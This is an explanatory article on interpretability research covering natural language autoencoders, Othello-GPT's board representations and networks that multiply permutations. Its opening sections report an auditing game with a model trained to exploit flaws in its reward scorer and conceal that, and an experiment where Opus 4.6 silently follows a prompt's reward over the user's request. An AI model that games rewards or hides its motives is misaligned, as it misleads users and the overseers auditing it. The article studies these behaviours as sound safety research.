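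Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with only other tools. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the documents that had taught the model about these flaws. It could have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation.

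In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model began to answer, as if the model had inferred that the user was not really an English speaker. From this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples. This was an external check on the explanations, since the examples were found only after the explanations had been read.

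### Editing an explanation to steer the model

An explanation can also supply a causal check of itself. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of its activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original text *z* and the edited text *z*′ through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

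Δ = *R*(*z*′) − *R*(*z*)

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

They did this only at the line break. With *α* at 0.5 or above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The researchers also tried a more precise intervention, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

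The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference, averaged over five explanations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

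The random vector is a fairly weak control. It suggests that an arbitrary push of the same size wouldn't have had this effect, but a direction for "penalty" might make the model more obedient to the user in general, whatever it represents about even numbers. Someone could test this by editing the explanation to say that *odd* numbers are penalised. If the direction carries information about which numbers are penalised, the answers should stay even, but if it only makes the model obedient, they should become odd.

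Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### Which claims are false

The explanation that mentioned the rabbit also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations. To measure how common they are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that could be checked against the passage and judge whether each was true, which it occasionally got wrong.

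| Type of claim | Example | Share supported by the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | It mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the passage. For example, one passage was about Korean historical records, and an explanation named a Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises people to read the explanations for their themes and to confirm anything important by another method. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method and reports in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that its outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions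 of the activation.

The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. This is surprising because true claims seem to help the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. But these were averages with a lot of noise, so the effect of deleting a single claim is weak evidence of whether it is true.

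*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a public autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B by changing claims instead of deleting them. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, and counted the reconstruction as depending on the claim if its score fell by more than a set threshold. Only 2.1% of the claims met this criterion at the middle of three thresholds, and 4.2% at the lowest. Yet the reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the gist.

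The 2.1% is a lower bound. In a control, a related test detected a topic in only 28% of cases where the activation was known to encode it. If the main test had the same detection rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the gist, so many of the details may not have been there. The verbalizer may add details anyway because the descriptions in its warm start were full of them.

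### Autoencoders started from false descriptions

In August 2026, another group of researchers tested how much the finished explanations depend on Claude's original guesses. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and varied the descriptions used in the warm start. They had a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, and their normal version reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

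In the mildest change, the researchers added a sentence attributed to the Roman senator Cato the Elder, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", to every description. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence, but it stopped within the first 100 of the 780 steps of reinforcement learning. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

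They then had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing the structure of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. This was harder to separate from the useful content, but training removed nearly all of it too. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither praised the city. So training can remove an opinion Claude has added to the descriptions, at least when the opinion doesn't help reconstruction.

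In the third experiment, Claude had to identify the features a model would use and then write something related to them but completely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

The researchers compared the normal and false-start versions on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each explanation into claims and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1, giving generous credit for claims that were partly right. The researchers call the average score plausibility, because a claim that fits the passage may still be wrong about what the model was computing.

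| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausibility after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausibility at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

At the end of training, the false-start version reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. Its claims had become slightly more plausible during reinforcement learning. The normal version's claims became much less plausible during that stage, even though its reconstructions improved, with FVE rising from 0.61 to 0.70.

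One passage about exercise equipment broke off mid-word, at "exer". The normal version described it as marketing for exercise and rehabilitation, which is partly right, and the false-start version called it a book. Both invented most of the details but correctly stated that the text ended with "exer".

One possible cause is that a few true details are enough for a good reconstruction. Claude nearly always gave the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. Earlier work had found that removing the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly mattered. The researchers also trained a version using only the final paragraphs of Claude's descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

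The other possible cause is that the false claims follow a pattern. If the verbalizer wrote about fishing villages whenever the passage concerned textiles, the reconstructor could learn to read "fishing villages" as "textiles". Dingeto found something like this in small artificial experiments where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's texts, the share of this wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the new reconstructor could still use true claims.

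Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in their own autoencoders. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. These tests would catch a code that depended on particular words, but they would miss one carried by the meaning of false claims, because a false claim about fishing villages keeps its meaning in French. An independently trained reconstructor, like the one Dingeto used, would be a better test for a code carried by meaning.

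The false-start experiment used one small, fairly old model and little training data. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims than any of these autoencoders, even though its FVE was lower, at about 0.61, so the very low plausibility may not carry over to larger models. The claims were judged against the passage, so it is also possible, though unlikely, that some of the "implausible" ones described something Qwen was really computing.

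### Two accounts that differ by one claim

A reconstructor might still rank a true explanation above a false one when the two are compared directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on 40 conversations, using a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor converted each candidate text into a vector, and the test selected the text whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation.

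The right explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Denamganaï then compared it with alternatives that differed in a single claim, such as one that changed the user's question from "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%, which is compatible with guessing. Swapping words without deliberately making a claim false gave results even closer to 50%, which suggests that the reconstructor is at most slightly sensitive to whether a claim is true.

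Making one claim in a description false, while keeping nearly the same wording, lowered the reconstruction score far less than a light paraphrase that kept every claim the same. The reconstructions typically missed the real activation by an angle of about 22°. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle *θ*, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos *θ*, so 22° gives a squared error of 0.146. The false claim widened the angle by an average of 0.06°, which raised the squared error by about 0.5%. The paraphrase widened it by 1.78°, which raised the squared error by about 17%.

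To get the 60.2% figure, Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanation was true, but the August experiments suggest that most claims by autoencoders for this model are false. If the conversation had not been about trademarks either, both versions would be false, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. The figure may therefore understate the reconstructor's sensitivity. The tiny change in angle doesn't depend on this assumption, and it agrees with Dingeto's finding that most specific claims hardly affect the reconstruction.

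### Identifying a state without explaining it

All of these measurements concern claims about the input text, but people mostly want natural language autoencoders for claims about what the model is planning, what it believes or why it gave an answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction can't confirm such claims, however high the FVE.

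They distinguish between identifying a state and characterising its role. In their example, an explanation describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state, and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The rest is a claim about what the state does. If someone replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector. If they moved it closer to the original, the false explanation would score higher.

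Šekrst and Geld illustrate a test of the role with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The claim that the model used Texas as an intermediate step predicted this kind of change and would have failed without it. By contrast, if a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would score the same, although only the first phrase hints at how Texas comes into the answer. Šekrst and Geld admit that the example is idealised, since a real activation contains much more than Texas.

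They also suggest a different reading of the deletion results. True claims mattered most to the reconstruction, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. We would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the passage's content, because true claims are usually the closest. Reconstruction would then often favour true claims, but it would not penalise a false claim that was close enough.

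The argument is clearly right about the loss, which compares vectors and doesn't measure whether any claim is true. But it doesn't show how often explanations are wrong about a state's role. If true statements about roles usually produced better reconstructions than false ones, the score would still be some evidence that an explanation is true. The score is weak evidence for claims about the passage, where this can be measured, and there are no comparable measurements for claims about roles.

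In the editing experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's choice of numbers. This looks like a counterexample, because it suggests that words about a state's role matter. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they reply that the new word only directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The researchers determined separately whether the state there plays the role the word suggests, by steering the model and observing its output. A wrong description that led to the same region would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

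They also think the reward experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew from it. Fraser-Taliente's team took it as evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before choosing a number. But the state might instead represent the prompt's instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have changed the answers in the same direction in either case. They raise the same objection to using these explanations to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested.

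This reply seems correct, and there is another reason for caution. A successful edit shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a direction that makes the model write about mice, which it could probably do even if the original explanation had been wrong about the rabbit. A useful control would be to make the same kind of edit to an explanation known to be false. If the steering worked just as well, success in the rabbit experiment would be little evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit".

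Šekrst and Geld suggest keeping the method and using its edits as a routine test of claims about roles. A researcher would change one such claim in an explanation and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the researcher would mark the claim as unverified, because the score had never supported it. If the reconstruction changed, the researcher could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaved as the claim implied. Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting the identifying and characterising parts of an explanation separately, so that readers can see which part the score supports.

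Fraser-Taliente's team checked its case studies by other methods and recommends that others do the same. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check descriptions of ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data, but for a concealed goal in a real model they have no known answer to check against, unlike in the auditing game.

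For the reward experiment, at least, a researcher could learn more by steering Opus 4.6 in the same way and then asking it which numbers the formula rewards. The model should still correctly answer that even numbers are rewarded if the steering only made odd numbers more likely, but it should answer wrongly if the steering changed what it represents about the reward. A wrong answer would rule out a mere tendency towards odd numbers, but it would not show whether the steering had changed a belief about the reward or a representation of the instructions, since either change could produce it.

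## Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

When a model is trained on a board game, researchers can work out the correct position from the list of moves. They usually have no such known answer when they study Claude. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello games and found that its activations encoded the board, with each square black, white or empty. A year later, other researchers got better results with simpler probes by labeling the same squares mine, yours or empty. Unlike in the earlier cases, the two descriptions never contradict each other about a position.

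### A model that sees only moves

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far away, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer model, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token such as "C5", and the model received no information about the rules or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that opened with C5 (a quarter of all possible games), had an error rate of 0.02%.

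Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Their linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three possible states. Their non-linear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can combine several pieces of information before classifying the square. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the model's layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
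|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A flexible probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. The untrained network is a control for this because its activations also carry traces of the moves. On that network, the non-linear probe did little better than the linear one.

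As a causal check, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the model's top *N* predictions, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach, and which therefore could not have appeared in training.

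Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". The conclusion mattered beyond Othello because many interpretability methods assume that networks represent features as directions.

### From colour to ownership

In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he came to doubt this conclusion. He noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. One of them seemed to detect white on one square and black on another when black was about to play, and the reverse when white was about to play. Both cases follow a single rule if the pieces are described by ownership, with the first square "theirs" and the second "mine". With a third square blank, the rule describes a diagonal line that makes a move on the blank square legal.

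Ownership is a convenient variable for a model that predicts both players' moves. If we swap the colour of every disc and whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. A network that represents ownership can therefore use one set of rules for both players.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested this systematically on the model trained on random games. The table gives the highest accuracy reached in any layer.

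| Labels for the squares | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would be right 61.8% of the time.

They also replaced the step-by-step adjustment with steering. To make a disc "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 without any edit. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method and 2.73 without any edit.

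Nanda reports that, before the result was known, Chris Olah predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, expected the representation itself to be non-linear.

### Three moves on the board

At the start of a game, D4 and E5 are black, D5 and E4 are white, and black moves first. Suppose black plays C5. This turns D5 black, because it is now between black discs at C5 and E5. White replies at C6 and turns D5 white again, because it is between C6 and E4. Black then plays D6 and turns D5 black again, because it is between D6 and D4. In the table, "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player who moves next.

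| After | Next to move | D4 | D5 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |
| White C6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours | white, yours |
| Black D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |

D4 stays black throughout, but its ownership changes with every move. D5 changes colour with every move, but it is always "yours".

Let *c* be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, *t* be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does, and *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

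*m* = *ct* and *c* = *mt*

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other without losing information. After white's move at C6, for example, D5 has *c* = −1 and *t* = 1, so *m* = −1, or "yours".

A linear probe can't do this conversion. Suppose the activations contain *m* along one direction and *t* along another. The probe calculates *am* + *bt* + *k*, where *a*, *b* and *k* are constants, and answers "black" if the result is positive. To be right in every case, it must satisfy four conditions:

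- *m* = 1, *t* = 1 (black): *a* + *b* + *k* > 0
- *m* = −1, *t* = −1 (black): −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0
- *m* = 1, *t* = −1 (white): *a* − *b* + *k* < 0
- *m* = −1, *t* = 1 (white): −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0

Adding the first two gives *k* > 0, and adding the last two gives *k* < 0, so no linear probe can meet all four. A non-linear probe needs only two hidden units, because

*mt* = ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) − 1

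where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Nanda suspects that the 2022 probe learned something like this.

This is the same exclusive-or pattern as in the "Banana" experiment, but Othello-GPT doesn't seem to have a separate direction for the combination, colour. Nanda trained a linear colour probe only on positions with black to move, where "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, and it was nearly perfect. A probe trained only on positions with white to move pointed in almost the opposite direction. A single probe trained on both kinds of position has to fit two directions that nearly cancel out.

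### What the linear colour probe was reading

The linear probe's 75% accuracy is no evidence that the activations contain anything about flipped discs, because a predictor that ignores flips can score higher. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a predictor that used only which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, and treated every disc as if it had kept its original colour. It was right 80% of the time, while the linear colour probe scored 74% in his tests.

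Garg calls the simple predictor's accuracy the floor and measures how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score a probe covers:

share of the gap = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

His non-linear colour probe covered 45% of the gap, and a linear ownership probe covered 92%. These figures may be too low, because he trained his probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did. The floor also depends on what information the simple predictor uses, and it would be higher if the predictor estimated flips with a rule of thumb.

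If a variable is easy to decode, that is some evidence that the network uses it, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations and so can read a linear feature directly. But each layer of Othello-GPT also contains a non-linear step much like the hidden layer of the 2022 probe, so the network could calculate colour from ownership and turn. A linear probe can also find information that the network never uses. Garg's comparison can't show which variable the network uses, because he did not test whether it uses the information the probes found.

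### Was "black" false?

The 2022 description was right about what information the activations contain, because the colour of nearly every disc can be recovered from them. But its claim that the representation was essentially non-linear was wrong, because the non-linearity came from probing for disc colour, which the network represented only indirectly.

The 2022 intervention can't show whether the network uses colour to choose its moves. In any single position, turning a black disc white is the same edit as transferring it from one player to the other. Both descriptions predict the same new legal moves, so the drop from 2.68 to 0.12 errors supports them equally.

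The two descriptions make different predictions about what adding a fixed direction does at different points in a game. Adding the "mine" direction for D4 should make the disc there black when black moves next and white when white moves next, whereas adding a "black" direction should make it black in both cases. Nanda and colleagues used the same directions in all 1,000 test positions. If black moved next in half of them and the directions represented colour, about half of the edits would have pushed the disc the wrong way, and the average number of errors would have been at least about 1.3. It was 0.10. This is good evidence that the directions represent ownership, provided that the positions included a reasonable mix of black and white to move.

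A more direct test would change the network's signal for whose turn it is, after the layers that compute the board state. If the later layers use ownership, the predicted moves should stay the same, because the legal moves depend only on which discs are "mine" and "yours". If they combine colour with turn, the model should predict the other player's moves.

So "black" and "mine" are rival descriptions only when they are claims about which variable the network uses. As reports of the position, they express the same information in different terms, so checking them against any list of boards couldn't show that one is better. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since black and white seem the obvious terms to a person looking at the board. They compare this to finding a neuron that tracks the squared distance between two objects in a network that calculates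 gravity. We could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and Newton's law uses the square. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer, but that seems too pessimistic when experiments can show which form the later layers respond to.

"Mine" can also be interpreted in two ways. Nanda and colleagues assigned ownership by whether the move number was odd or even, which normally shows whose turn it is. But a player with no legal move must pass, so the other player moves twice in a row. After a pass, "belongs to the player who moves next" and "has the colour that goes with this move number" give opposite answers for every disc. According to Garg, passes are not marked in the input, yet the model's top prediction after a pass is still legal 98.67% of the time. That would be difficult if the model used only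 the move number, so "belongs to the player who moves next" is probably the right description. Checking the ownership probes on these positions would be a better test.

### One board or many local rules

The success of the mine-and-yours description doesn't show that Othello-GPT keeps a single consistent board or works it out by a general method. Even with 99.6% accuracy per square, the board could be inconsistent. If errors on different squares were independent, only 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%, of boards would be entirely correct.

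Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the board wasn't the whole explanation. If the model works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and more often towards the end. This happened even when the researchers checked only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may use a shortcut. Yet editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

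Later work found that many of the calculations are local, whereas someone programming Othello would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it everywhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues identified in 2024. If someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is correct when A4 and D4 trap the two discs between them. But the neuron's rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs or whether D4 is occupied, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

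Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from up to four successive yes/no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine" or whether the last move flipped D1. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced the activations of neurons above this threshold with the trees' outputs, but did much worse when they removed those neurons.

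Singh and colleagues also tested the rules one at a time. Suppose that, according to the trees, certain neurons respond when a diagonal line makes H3 legal. Ablating those neurons should make H3 less likely in such positions, but not in positions where only a different line makes it legal. Averaged over all 60 squares, the move's probability fell by 0.057 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. They describe the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger for the predicted lines, but that applies only to how often the probability nearly vanished, and only outside the central 16 squares. Even there, it fell below 1% of its original value in just 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.76% for the other lines. Ablating the neurons has roughly the effects the rules predict, but other mechanisms can evidently produce the same moves.

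The trees don't provide another test of colour against ownership, because Singh and colleagues gave them only ownership labels. Fitting the same kind of trees to colour and turn would help test this. If ownership is the right variable, those trees should generally have to be larger. Describing the neuron Nanda noticed, for example, takes one combination of conditions in terms of ownership and two in terms of colour.

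Local rules don't explain everything, either. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's 2025 work on circuits that carry changes of ownership across the whole board from one move to the next, and their own method can't describe these circuits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. The features are therefore less likely to be an accident of one network, but similar features could come from one general method or from similar collections of local rules.

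*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a weak sense of "world model" from a strong one. The weak sense requires only that a probe can read the world's current state, such as the position on the board, off the activations. For the strong sense, the model also has to keep that picture coherent, make use of it and cope with situations it has not met before. The survey reports that an Othello model trained on random games passed tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed. It concludes that models learn only as much of a world's structure as their data require. But Li and colleagues' data contained well over 100 times as many random games as championship games, so the number of games may matter as much as their variety.

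These findings count against the broader claim that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of Othello as a person would state them, but not against "mine" as a description of the board features. A network can produce a mostly coherent board from many local rules if the rules correct one another, so passing a coherence test doesn't show how the network computes the board. Its errors might show this. If it relies on rules like the one for A4, its errors should be concentrated in positions where several of those rules are wrong at once, whereas we would have no particular reason to expect a general method for flipping discs to fail there.

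## Networks that multiply group elements: two published explanations of one computation

In 2023, two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same mathematical task and published different explanations of the whole computation. Their disagreement was broader than the one about Othello-GPT's board, where the only question is which of two descriptions the network uses. The conditions were close to ideal for interpretability, because the task is exactly defined and has few enough inputs to test them all.

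### Six permutations of three objects

Three objects in places 1, 2 and 3 can be rearranged in six ways, called permutations. The permutation 231 sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Doing one permutation after another always gives one of the six, 123 changes nothing, and each permutation has one that undoes it. These properties make the six permutations a group, called S₃. The product *xy* means "do *y*, then *x*". For example, 231 × 213 = 321. The first digit is 3 because 213 sends the object in place 1 to place 2, and 231 then sends it to place 3. The other digits are found the same way. The order matters, since 213 × 231 = 132.

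Both teams mainly studied networks that learned the products in S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The input is a pair *x*, *y*, and the network gives a score to each of the 120 possible answers *z*. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number that depends on *x* to a number that depends on *y*, and a ReLU sets the sum to 0 if it is negative. The scores are then

score(*z*) = Σ *u*ᵢ(*z*) · ReLU[*L*ᵢ(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*y*)]

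where *u*ᵢ(*z*) is neuron *i*'s output weight for *z*. (Some versions also add a constant for each *z*.) The networks trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. They memorised those pairs first and only much later began to get the others right, so by the end they had some general method.

### Multiplying matrices

In group theory, a representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. This meaning is unrelated to what a feature represents. A simple representation of S₃ uses 3×3 permutation matrices. If a permutation sends object 1 to place 3, its matrix has a 1 in column 1, row 3, and zeros in the rest of that column.

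These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction gives a representation by 2×2 matrices, which rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle with corners labelled 1, 2 and 3. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works in three steps:

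1. It converts *x* and *y* into matrices *ρ*(*x*) and *ρ*(*y*).
2. It multiplies them to get *ρ*(*xy*).
3. It scores each *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *ρ*(*xy*)*ρ*(*z*⁻¹), where *z*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *z*.

The trace is largest for the right answer. Repeating any permutation enough times returns everything to its starting position, so the eigenvalues of its matrix all have absolute value 1. The trace is their sum, so for a *d*×*d* matrix it can't exceed *d*, and it equals *d* only for the identity matrix. If no other permutation shares the identity's matrix, the trace equals *d* only when *z* = *xy*.

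For permutation matrices, the trace counts the objects that *xy* and *z* send to the same place. The trace of the 2×2 matrix is always one less than that count. If the product is 321, the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate *z* | Objects sent to the same place as by 321 | Trace of the 2×2 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 321 | 3 | 2 |
| 123, 231, 312 | 1 | 0 |
| 132, 213 | 0 | −1 |

In their main S₅ network, Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of two irreducible representations. The sign representation assigns each permutation +1 or −1, depending on whether it is made from an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices and is the S₅ counterpart of the triangle.

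The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The input weights varied in only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for each entry of the 4×4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 to the sign representation, and 2 never fired. The team also recovered the product's matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly.

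They then ablated parts of the hidden layer and measured the loss. Removing the directions for the product's 4×4 matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 of a network that gives all 120 answers the same score. Removing the parts that depended only on *x* or only on *y* had no effect, as the account predicts. The team found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

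### Tracking cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, training 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that one neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value belonged to the same coset.

A subgroup is a group inside a group. In S₃, the permutations 123 and 132 form a subgroup because both leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. For example, applying 123 and 132 first and 213 second gives 213 and 231, which both send object 1 to place 2. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six permutations by where they send object 1. If we instead use the subgroup that leaves object 3 in place, and apply its permutations second, the cosets sort the six permutations by which object ends up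 in place 3.

S₅ has only 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could check every neuron against all of them. They divided the variance within the cosets by the neuron's total variance and looked for the subgroup with the lowest ratio. The lowest ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below one in a million for the vast majority of those. Removing the neurons whose ratio was not below 1 left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

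### A coset neuron worked by hand

Suppose a neuron in a network for S₃ has to help determine whether the product *xy* sends object 1 to place 3. Only 312 and 321 do this. Since *y* acts first, this happens exactly when *y* sends object 1 to the place that *x* sends to place 3. The neuron can test this using a value for each place, 1 for place 1, 0 for place 2 and −1 for place 3. *L*(*x*) is the value of the place that *x* sends to place 3, and *R*(*y*) is minus the value of the place to which *y* sends object 1. The table shows their sum.

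| | *y* sends object 1 to place 1 (*R* = −1) | to place 2 (*R* = 0) | to place 3 (*R* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* fills place 3 from place 1 (*L* = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| from place 2 (*L* = 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| from place 3 (*L* = −1) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is 0 only along the diagonal, where the product sends object 1 to place 3. For 231 × 213, *y* sends object 1 to place 2 and *x* moves the object in place 2 to place 3, so *L* and *R* are both 0. The product is 321, which sends object 1 to place 3.

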